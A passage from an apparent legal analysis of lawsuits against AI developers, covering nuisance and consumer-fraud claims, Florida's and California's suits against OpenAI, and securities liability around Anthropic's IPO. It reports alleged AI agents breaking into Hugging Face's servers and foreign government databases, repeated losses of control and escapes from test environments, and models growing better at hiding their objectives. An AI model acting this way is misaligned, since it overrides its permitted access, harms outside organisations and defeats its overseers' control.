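Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety and control problems increasingly persuasive, but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. He also thinks the plaintiffs confuse not fully understanding AI models with being unable to control them. Aircraft and medicines are not perfectly predictable either, and regulators allow them because companies can test and monitor the risks. This is a good objection to a total freeze, but a weaker one to a narrower order requiring companies to contain their agents during tests, which the nonprofits might have had a better chance of winning.

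Public officials have asked for comparable orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued.

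No ruling has been reported in the nonprofits' case as of late November 2026. Meta declined to comment on the filing, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

### Public nuisance and who may sue over it

The nonprofits' lawyer, former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, says in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* that the developers are causing a public nuisance by knowingly building and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks. But the complaint's caption cites only the UCL, so the nonprofits appear to be borrowing nuisance law instead of suing under it directly.

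Under section 3493 of the Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it was "specially injurious" to that person, which generally means the harm differed in kind from what everyone else suffered. Nonprofits that fear a catastrophe share that fear with the rest of the public, so it probably doesn't meet this test. Under the UCL, they can instead try to base standing on the resources they diverted in response to the breach.

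Developers will probably argue that such a UCL claim evades section 3493, which expressly limits which private plaintiffs may sue. Plaintiffs can cite *Stop Youth Addiction* in response, because a limit on who may sue under the borrowed law does not normally apply to a UCL claim. But the cigarette statute in that case merely lacked a private right of action, and a court could give more weight to section 3493's express limit.

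OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, which is plainly different from the general risk that the public faces. Hugging Face could therefore sue for public nuisance directly, without using the UCL, and ask for damages, although OpenAI would dispute that an attack on one company interfered with a public right.

### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

Neither barrier applies to Attorney General Bonta's suit of 16 November 2026, which uses both laws. Proposition 64 restricts only private plaintiffs, so the attorney general can bring a UCL claim for the people of California without having lost anything. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets an authorised public officer sue to end a public nuisance without having suffered a special injury.

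According to IBTimes UK, the UCL claim concerns both misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's development and testing and unauthorised access by its agents to other organisations' systems. The allegation most relevant to frameworks is in the fourth paragraph of the complaint, where the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

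The opening paragraphs do not identify these policies, which could include OpenAI's published framework or only confidential rules for its researchers. This matters because breaking a confidential rule violates SB 53 only if the framework also required the company to follow it. The caption also does not show whether the state relies on SB 53, since a UCL claim can borrow laws that the caption does not list.

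California argues under nuisance law that the social value of unsafe testing is too low to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online, according to IBTimes UK. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state cites possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions. OpenAI can object that most of these attacks have not happened. The incidents that have happened will probably matter more, and the state says they include access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

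In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld the liability under nuisance law of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was poisonous. The companies had to pay for removing the hazard and eventually settled for $305 million. But the interference with public health was easier to prove than a risk from future tests, because the paint was already on the walls of many homes.

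The state wants the court to order OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget. It also wants OpenAI to return money acquired through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The complaint's title lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. It does not mention the "monetary damages" that NPR reports, and the UCL does not provide for damages.

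The civil penalties could be small or very large, depending on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation and imposed the requested $2,500 per violation on both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted misleading messages to the public, the total could be far higher. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

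The UCL also authorises district attorneys and some city attorneys to sue. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court allowed a district attorney to seek penalties for violations outside his own county. A local prosecutor who believed a developer had broken its framework could therefore base a UCL claim on the SB 53 violation and seek the UCL's penalties, even though only the attorney general can recover SB 53's own penalty.

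## When is a safety framework false advertising?

A safety framework can be false advertising if it contains a specific false statement about how the developer tests or protects its models, and if that statement helped persuade customers to pay. Both conditions are hard to meet, because a cautious developer can write a framework too vague to be false, and few subscribers are likely to have read the framework.

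A deception claim does not depend on SB 53. The plaintiff argues that the developer misled its customers, so she can use sales pages, blog posts and interviews that repeat the framework's promises. She can also use voluntary frameworks from before 2026.

### The three claims

California gives misled customers three overlapping claims. The first, under the fraudulent branch of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), is easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), the plaintiff has to show only that "members of the public are likely to be deceived". Even a true statement can violate this law if it misleads people.

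The False Advertising Law, which begins at section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code, covers untrue or misleading statements that a business makes to sell property or services. A business violates the law only if it knew the statement was untrue or misleading, or could have found out by taking reasonable care. An honest and reasonable mistake is therefore not a violation, and SB 53's good-faith exception is similar. Any violation of the False Advertising Law also violates the UCL.

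The Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbids sellers from claiming that goods or services have characteristics they lack or meet standards they do not meet. A subscriber could argue that a developer did both by selling access to a model as safety-tested when the developer had skipped the tests.

| | Who can sue privately | What a private plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, fraudulent branch | Anyone who lost money or property | Restitution, injunction |
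| False Advertising Law | Anyone who lost money or property | Restitution, injunction |
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Individuals who bought for personal, family or household use and suffered some damage | Damages, including punitive damages, as well as restitution and an injunction |

Only the Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages, but it excludes business customers, who may care most about a model's security. A consumer who wants damages must also give the company 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem.

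A developer might argue that this act does not cover AI models. The act applies to "goods", meaning tangible items, and to "services", and some federal judges have held that software is neither. This argument would be awkward for OpenAI, which describes its product as a software-based service in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

### Does a document required by law count as advertising?

Whether a safety framework is false advertising depends partly on the First Amendment, which protects political and scientific statements much more strongly than commercial ones. A state can ban false commercial speech, but if a framework is not commercial speech, its developer has a strong constitutional defence against all three claims.

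*Kasky* is the leading California case on what counts as commercial speech. In the 1990s, journalists and campaigners accused Nike of tolerating low pay, physical abuse and toxic chemicals in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said workers were safe from abuse and earned on average double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, claiming these statements were false.

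By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court held that Nike's statements were commercial speech. It considered three elements:

- the speaker, who is usually someone selling goods or services;
- the audience, which is usually made up of customers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters and reviewers;
- the content, which usually consists of factual claims about the speaker's products or operations, made to promote sales.

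Nike met all three conditions. It sold shoes, and university athletic departments bought them. In one letter to a newspaper, Nike asked people to remember its factory record "during the shopping season". Nike's participation in a public debate made no difference, although its opinions on globalisation remained fully protected. The court did not decide whether Nike had said anything false.

The US Supreme Court agreed to review *Kasky* but dismissed the case in 2003, according to *Nike v. Kasky Definition Commercial Speech*. The decision therefore remains the law in California, though the constitutional question is less settled than if the Court had ruled on it.

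A framework resembles Nike's statements in important ways. Developers sell access to their models, and in a framework they make factual claims about their own operations, which they can check more easily than anyone else. Reporters read these documents, and business customers may read them before buying.

The best argument for distinguishing *Kasky* is that Nike chose to speak, while SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework. The developer can argue that it published the framework to comply with the law, not to promote sales. The same argument helps the developer under the False Advertising Law, which requires intent to sell.

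This argument also weakens one of the court's reasons for giving commercial speech less protection. The court thought liability would not silence Nike, because a company that wants to sell shoes will keep talking about them. A developer can't stop publishing its framework either, but the threat of class actions would give it another reason to make the framework vaguer.

A plaintiff can reasonably reply that SB 53 dictates the topics of a framework but lets the developer choose its promises, and does not require false ones. The major developers also published frameworks before any state required them to, presumably because they saw some benefit in it. Under *Kasky*, an advertisement aimed mainly at consumers remains commercial speech even if the company also wants to influence lawmakers. The developer would answer that its framework is aimed mainly at officials and only secondarily at customers.

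California courts look closely at what a company's statement is about. According to Syfert's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc*, an appeals court in *Weather Group v. McDonald's USA* (2025) contrasted a statement by McDonald's with Nike's claims about its factories. A developer's promise about how it tests its models seems much closer to Nike's claims, because both concern how the company makes what it sells.

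A court could reasonably rule either way if a developer only posts its framework on its website. The developer's position is much worse if it also uses the framework's promises to sell its models, because no law requires it to have a sales representative send the framework to a bank that is choosing between two models, or to advertise the tests that the framework requires in a launch announcement.

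### Did the customer rely on it?

A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the deception. In the California Supreme Court's *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), smokers accused cigarette companies of misleading the public for decades about addiction and disease. The court held that the plaintiff who leads such a class action must have actually relied on the misleading statements. The other members of the class do not each have to prove reliance.

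The statement doesn't have to be the only reason for the purchase. The plaintiff can ask the court to infer reliance if the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable person would have considered it important. But she can't have relied on a document she never came across, directly or indirectly.

A subscriber who read an AI developer's safety framework before paying for its model could lead a class action. A subscriber who instead read a news article describing the framework's promise of outside testing has a plausible case, because companies expect reporters to repeat what they publish. A subscriber who chose the model because a friend liked it could not lead a class action but might still receive a refund as a member of the class.

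The court relaxed the rule for long advertising campaigns, so a plaintiff suing over one does not have to identify the particular advertisements that persuaded her. The class in the tobacco case covered people who smoked in California during a period of almost eight years, and the alleged campaign went back much further. A developer that has spent years presenting itself as the safe choice in advertisements, interviews and product launches might be running such a campaign, but a single document on a company's website is not one.

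Even if the plaintiff relied on the framework, the court will ask how a reasonable consumer would have understood it. A reasonable consumer is an ordinary member of the public, neither an expert nor unusually gullible. If the company aimed a statement at a particular group, such as corporate security officers, the court will ask how a reasonable member of that group would have understood it.

The reasonable consumer test is hard to apply to technical promises. A developer might promise extra safeguards for models with "High" capability, which its framework defines over several pages. An ordinary subscriber may understand "High" quite differently, or attach no particular meaning to it. But a developer can't always rely on the small print to correct a bold claim made elsewhere. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), a federal appeals court held that parents did not have to check the ingredient list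 on a toddler snack to find out whether it contained the fruits pictured on the front. If a developer advertised its model as "fully tested for dangerous capabilities," a court could similarly decide that subscribers did not have to look for an exception on page 19 of its framework.

### Promises, forecasts and vague assurances

Vague praise of one's own product, which lawyers call puffery, is not false advertising, because nobody can prove it untrue and reasonable people do not rely on it. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California appeals court treated a satellite company's promise of "crystal clear" video as puffery, but found that the company's promise of 50 channels was a factual claim that could go to trial.

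Claims about safety can be factual too. In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the maker of a golf training device claimed on the carton and instruction booklet that the ball was completely safe and would not hit the player. The ball hit a teenage boy on the head. The California Supreme Court treated the claim as a statement of fact and held the company liable. Developers rarely call their models "completely safe", probably partly because they would be taking a similar risk.

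The following are real statements by OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman. The first paraphrases a commitment in the company's framework, and the other two appear in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI.

| Statement | Type | Could it support a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with High capability in a dangerous field (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | Specific promise | Yes, if it deployed such a model without them |
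| AI will bring "astounding triumphs", such as fixing the climate (Altman's blog, September 2024) | Forecast | Almost certainly not |
| Safety is "core to our mission" (OpenAI's website) | Vague assurance | Probably not on its own |

Under California fraud law, a company that breaks a specific promise lied only if, when it made the promise, it did not intend to keep it. Florida alleges, for example, that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but gave the team only 1% to 2%. If OpenAI meant to keep the pledge and later changed its mind, the pledge was not a lie, although a gap that large is some evidence that OpenAI never meant to keep it.

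A framework differs from a single announcement because it stays on the website. Suppose a developer promises outside testing in January and decides in June to stop paying for it, but leaves the promise online until December. The promise was honest when the developer made it, but from June it misleads anyone who reads it as a description of what the company does. Customers who subscribed after June therefore have a stronger claim than those who subscribed earlier.

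Transparency reports may be more useful to plaintiffs than frameworks. A framework describes what the developer intends to do, while a transparency report on a new model has to summarise the assessments the developer has already carried out. If the developer reports a test that never took place, the plaintiff does not have to prove what the developer intended when it published the framework.

### The plaintiff has to prove that the statement is false

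In California, a private false advertising claim requires more than the complaint that a developer has not shown that its safeguards work. Critics of AI companies often make that complaint, and it may be fair.

The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003). The council sued a company that sold 50 homeopathic remedies for problems ranging from stress to snoring. The council had not tested any of the remedies, but its expert testified that homeopathy in general does not work. The council argued that the company should have to prove its claims. The court disagreed, because a plaintiff has to prove that an advertising claim is false or misleading.

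Under section 17508 of California's Business and Professions Code, the attorney general, district attorneys, city attorneys and the state's consumer affairs director can demand the evidence behind an advertising claim, but private plaintiffs can't. The California Court of Appeal thought this was a sensible way to protect businesses from harassment, since otherwise anyone could force a company to justify its advertising just by suing.

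Federal courts follow the same rule. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied it to a suit over the supplement SeroVital. The court said that private plaintiffs must show injury from relying on "marketing statements that were actually false", as quoted in Sidley's *Ninth Circuit Reaffirms No Private Cause of Action* (2017). FindLaw's *Kwan v. SanMedica International* shows that the ruling covered the Consumers Legal Remedies Act as well as the UCL. A federal court in California applied the rule again in 2025, according to Syfert's *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc*.

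How much this rule hurts a plaintiff depends on the statement she challenges. If the developer said that outside experts test every model before release, one internal email admitting that no outside expert tested the latest model could prove the statement false. If the developer said that its safeguards make a biological attack very unlikely, she would need experts to test the safeguards and persuade a court that they fail. Deception claims therefore work best against promises about procedure, which are often the weakest basis for a negligence claim.

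### What a refund would be worth

Suppose a subscriber paid $20 a month for six months and shows that the false safety promise accounted for 10% of the price. Her restitution is 10% of $120, or $12. For a class of a million subscribers in the same position, the total is $12 million, or 12 times the maximum penalty under SB 53 for a single violation.

Proving the 10% is hard when the safeguard mainly protects people other than the customer. Plaintiffs usually hire an expert to run a survey in which people choose between versions of a product with different features and prices. Users of a free version would receive no refund because they paid nothing.

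Customers who prove that a company misled them may still recover no money. In the tobacco litigation, the trial judge found that Philip Morris had misled smokers about light cigarettes but awarded them nothing. An appeals court upheld that decision in *In re Tobacco Cases II* (2015) because the smokers had not shown that the cigarettes were worth less than they had paid.

The size of the class matters just as much. A defendant can move many large class actions to federal court, where judges usually limit the class to people exposed to the misleading statement. If only 5% of the million subscribers saw the safety promise, the total falls to $600,000, which is less than the maximum SB 53 penalty for one violation. Arbitration clauses in the subscribers' contracts could reduce the total further.

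Federal courts also limit restitution. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), a consumer dropped her claim for damages shortly before trial and asked for $32 million in restitution instead. The Ninth Circuit refused because she had not shown that damages were inadequate. A consumer with a good damages claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act should therefore keep it.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

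On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. This is a public suit, but customers could use the arguments in several of its ten counts. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, like California's consumer laws, forbids statements likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI engaged in five kinds of deception. Two involve statements about safety, in that OpenAI assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and falsely claimed that it went through adequate safety testing. The other three allegations are that OpenAI exaggerated what ChatGPT can do, gave it a misleadingly human manner and failed to warn of its dangers. A separate count for fraudulent misrepresentation is based on OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

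The allegation about testing relies partly on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Florida says required extensive evaluation by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors for high-risk systems. The state contrasts this with the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o in 2024, which the Raine family also cites, and alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Members of the team responsible for the tests later said the process had been "squeezed".

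A private plaintiff could copy this theory more easily than the others, since it compares a published procedure with what the company did. OpenAI also published that framework voluntarily, before SB 53, so it could not argue that the law required publication. But Florida's own description gives OpenAI a possible defence, because the requirement applied to high-risk systems and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as medium risk overall. The plaintiff would need to find a promise that covered GPT-4o, or show that the rating was wrong.

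The statement about teenagers is a reasonable second choice. A parent who bought a subscription after seeing it could prove reliance more easily than someone who claims to have studied the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could argue that "helps keep" does not promise complete safety. The parent would reply that "by default" is a claim about how the product works, which a court can check.

The claim about OpenAI's mission is much weaker when a private plaintiff brings it. A company can sincerely regard safety as central to its mission and still make bad decisions about safety. A California judge would also probably dismiss the phrase as puffery if it stood alone.

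California courts allow a failure-to-warn claim only if the missing information contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose it. Since January, SB 53 has required large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, which may create that duty for catastrophic risks. The law would not help a parent who complains that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm.

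Under its deceptive practices act, Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect these penalties, but a customer who lost money can sue for actual damages. The act does not cover personal injury or death, so the families whose stories make up much of the complaint would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

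## When can investors sue over statements in a safety framework?

Investors can sue when a developer makes a specific false statement about its safety practices and they lose money on its shares once the truth comes out. They usually also have to prove that the developer lied or was extremely reckless, unless the statement appeared in the documents for a share offering. The sums can be much larger than in a false advertising case, where a misled subscriber might get back $12, because a large developer's shareholders can lose billions of dollars in a day.

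These claims arise under federal law, so they do not depend on SB 53 or California's consumer laws. Investors sue for their own losses and keep what they win, unlike shareholders who sue directors on the company's behalf.

### Which developers have shareholders who can sue

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have traded publicly for years. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. OpenAI is still private. It has filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*.

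Investors in a private company can also sue for securities fraud, but each must normally prove that the false statement influenced their decision to invest. A venture capital fund that asked OpenAI about its safety tests and received a false answer could prove this, but an employee who accepted shares without reading the framework could not.

Investors generally cannot sue one company over false statements that affected the shares of another. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by people who had bought shares in a company that later merged with the electric car maker Lucid, because the alleged falsehoods were about Lucid. Alphabet and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. If Anthropic misled the public about its safeguards and Amazon's shares fell as a result, Amazon's shareholders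 would probably have no claim against Anthropic.

### What Rule 10b-5 requires

Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the main federal rule against securities fraud. It forbids false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, and courts have long let private investors sue under it.

Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that outside experts tested a new model for dangerous cyber capabilities, as its framework requires, but no outsider had tested it. Two months later an employee reveals this, and the share price drops from $100 to $88.

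An investor must first identify a false or misleading statement. As in a false advertising case, the transparency report is easier to use than the framework, which consists mostly of promises. A federal safe harbour also protects many forward-looking statements by established public companies, for example if the company attached meaningful warnings to them.

The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that an omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer could therefore leave a skipped test out of its financial reports, but it would take a greater risk if it published a list of the tests it ran under its framework and let readers assume the list was complete.

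The statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it significant alongside the other available information. A statement in a safety framework could meet this test because a developer that broke the framework might have to withdraw its best model, or might lose banks and hospitals as customers. The developer could point out that SB 53's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, but the fine is a poor measure of these losses. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be about 0.003% of that revenue.

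Intent is often the hardest element to prove. The investor must show that the developer knew the statement was false or was so reckless that it amounted to knowing. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts in the complaint must make this at least as likely as any innocent explanation, and the investor usually has to meet that standard before seeing any internal documents. The inference of intent is strong if the executive who approved the transparency report had received an email saying that the outside test was cancelled. But if a junior researcher had told the executive that every test was complete, the developer was probably just careless.

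SB 53 may make it harder for executives to claim ignorance. The law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety reports and to share those reports at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. An executive who received a report in March about the missing test could not easily claim in May that they didn't know about it.

Reliance is easier to prove for shareholders of a public company than for customers. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court allowed investors to presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects all public material information. An investor who relies on the price therefore relies indirectly on the false statement, even without having read the framework. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price. In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher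 Retirement System* (2021), the court said that judges should consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it affected the price, because vague assurances are less likely to do so.

Finally, the investor must prove that the falsehood caused her loss. She has to show that the truth came out in some form and that the price fell because of it, not just that she paid too much. If the developer announced poor sales on the same day as the employee's disclosure, she needs an expert to separate the two effects.

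Whether a revelation counts as a disclosure of the truth also depends on its source. In *In re BofI Holding* (2020), the Ninth Circuit accepted a whistleblower's lawsuit against a bank as such a disclosure, but rejected anonymous blog posts based on public records. An insider's report that a developer skipped a test would resemble the whistleblower's suit. A watchdog's comparison of a published framework with a published transparency report would reveal less, because in theory the share price already reflected both documents. An official investigation does not usually prove anything by itself, so a fall in the share price after a subpoena may not count unless later news confirms the suspicion.

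### Safety statements that supported a claim

The closest precedent is probably the case against SolarWinds, a software company that published a security statement on its website. The company said it enforced strong passwords, limited employees' access to sensitive systems and followed a recognised cybersecurity standard. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia, had planted malicious code in its updates. Its shares lost about a third of their value by the end of the month.

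Investors sued SolarWinds, alleging, among other things, that an update server had used the password "solarwinds123". A federal judge in Texas let most of the case proceed in 2022, and SolarWinds settled for $26 million. The SEC brought its own case in New York. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of it in 2024 but let the fraud claims based on the company's security statement proceed. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could also read it on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

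A frontier AI framework is very similar to the security statement in SEC v. SolarWinds. It is a technical document on a company's website, mostly about internal procedures, and few investors read it. Judge Engelmayer allowed fraud claims based on SolarWinds' security statement to proceed, but found vaguer remarks about security in the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts too general to support a claim. A developer's framework could therefore be more useful to investors who sue than its chief executive's speeches about safety.

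The mining company Vale made similarly concrete claims when it told investors that outside auditors had certified its dams as stable. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho, in Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. Investors alleged that Vale knew the dam was unsafe and that the audits were unreliable, and a federal judge in New York let part of their suit proceed in 2020. The SEC later sued too, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle that case in 2023. AI developers make the same kind of claim when they report that an outside evaluator has checked a model. If they pressured the evaluator or withheld information from it, the report could mislead investors even though the evaluation took place.

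BP's investors found it harder to establish their losses than to challenge the company's statements. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP assured investors that it was improving process safety and introducing a new safety management system across its operations. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. Investors said BP had failed to disclose that the system excluded contractor-owned rigs such as Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas dismissed many of their claims but let some go ahead, including those about the system's reach.

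The investors who had bought before the explosion then failed to obtain a class action. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that they could not measure their damages the same way for everyone. They wanted compensation for the whole fall in the share price because, they argued, they would never have bought shares if they had known the true risk. But some investors would have bought anyway, at a slightly lower price. Investors who bought after the explosion had a simpler claim, that BP had understated the flow of oil, and BP settled with them for $175 million.

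*Ludlow* could greatly reduce what investors recover after an AI disaster. Suppose a developer's secret breach of its framework raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, and a disaster would take $60 off the share price. An investor who bought without knowing about the breach overpaid by roughly 60 cents, which is the added 1% chance of losing $60. If the disaster happens, she loses the full $60. She will argue that the hidden risk caused the entire loss, and the developer will argue that she knowingly accepted a 1% risk of the same disaster. Courts have not settled this, but a large fall in the share price does not guarantee large damages.

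### General assurances and opinions

Investors usually lose if the company only said that it took compliance seriously. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the health insurer Cigna had said in its annual reports that it had policies and procedures to comply with the law, and in its code of ethics that employees should act with integrity. In January 2016 the Medicare regulator barred Cigna from enrolling new members in certain plans because of serious compliance failures, and Cigna's shares fell. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit, describing it as an attempt to turn "banal and vague corporate statements" and a regulatory violation into securities fraud.

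Much of the language in a typical framework, such as "We maintain governance processes to ensure implementation," would fail for the same reason as the statements in Cigna. "Our safety committee reviewed the test results before this release" is closer to the statements in SolarWinds or Vale, because the investor can show whether the committee met.

Companies can also protect themselves by stating an opinion instead of a fact. The pharmacy company Omnicare said in its offering documents that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that a reasonable investor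 would expect to hear about how it formed the opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards keep catastrophic risk low" is fairly safe from investor lawsuits if it believes this and has properly tested the safeguards. If its security team had objected, or it had never tested the safeguards on the released version of the model, investors would have a good argument that the opinion misled them.

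### Warnings about things that have already happened

Developers warn investors about many dangers, which usually protects the developers from lawsuits. However, a warning can be misleading if the company describes a danger as only a possibility after it has already occurred.

Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that improper access to users' data could harm its business. It had known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on its users. The shares fell sharply in March 2018, when the press reported how widely the firm had misused the data. In *In re Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that investors could sue because Facebook had presented the misuse as hypothetical. They did not have to show that the misuse had already damaged Facebook's business when the company issued the warning. The US Supreme Court agreed to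 review the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling stands.

Alphabet had lost a similar appeal in 2021. Google had found a software bug that exposed private information on its Google+ social network, but its next quarterly reports said its risks had not materially changed. The company settled for $350 million in 2024.

These rulings are especially useful to investors in AI developers, most of which are based in states the Ninth Circuit covers. If a developer warns that its agents "could" escape a test environment when they have already done so five times, it may have misled investors, even if its safety framework doesn't mention escapes. But not every earlier incident makes a warning misleading. If an agent once briefly reached a forbidden website, that is weak evidence that a warning about agents attacking hospitals was misleading.

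### Section 11 and offering documents

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC. This statement includes the prospectus that the company gives to buyers. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue if, when the registration statement took effect, it contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact that it needed to include. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that underwrite the offering can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defense.

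| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement likely to influence investors | The registration statement |
| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the company's securities | People who can trace their shares to that registration statement |
| Intent | The investor must prove it | Not required |
| Reliance | Required, but often presumed | Usually not required |
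| Cause of the loss | The investor must prove it | The defendant must disprove it |
| Main limit on damages | The amount the investor overpaid | The offering price |

A company sued under Section 11 has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53, so it can be liable to everyone who bought the shares if it sincerely but wrongly says in its prospectus that it follows its framework. The federal safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not apply to an initial public offering either, although judges can still take clear warnings into account.

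To sue under Section 11, an investor has to identify a false statement in the registration statement, or show that something in it was misleading because facts were left out. Posting a safety framework on the company's website is not enough to bring it under Section 11.

### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its initial public offering of 1,127,000,000 Class A shares at $83 each, including 147 million extra shares bought by the underwriters. The offering raised about $93.5 billion before expenses. About $91.6 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November. Earlier reports of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 are out of date; The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* describes those figures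 as the initial plan.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its first page that the company's status as a public benefit corporation is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility." Under *Singh v. Cigna*, a court would almost certainly consider this too general to be false. The description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the directors, is more specific. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company, a claim an investor could check.

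Most of the prospectus's statements about safety are warnings. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These warnings are not promises to comply with SB 53, and they make it harder for investors to argue that Anthropic hid the danger.

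Anthropic says that safety incidents could harm its business. This helps investors, because the company would struggle to argue later that a serious safety failure was immaterial.

The *Facebook* ruling matters for the warnings that Anthropic phrased as possibilities, such as "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If, by 18 November, Anthropic had already discovered such capabilities only after deploying a model and had not disclosed this, investors could argue that the warning was misleading. Anthropic did not treat every risk as hypothetical. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do.

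In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argues that the company was too reassuring, playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The first criticism could help an investor who says that the prospectus understated the risks. The second could weaken that investor's case, because a company that promises few sacrifices for safety has fewer promises to break. The prospectus also has 93 pages of risk factors, including a warning about threats to humanity's existence, so investors would have little success arguing that they did not know AI could be dangerous.

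Anthropic's detailed promises are in two other documents. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, covers cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as AI sabotage and loss of control. It calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework". Whether a document is voluntary hardly matters under Rule 10b-5, because a false statement in either one can mislead investors. But investors have to find the right version, since the voluntary policy went from version 3.0 in February to version 3.4 on 8 July, according to its cover.

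### What a 10% fall could cost

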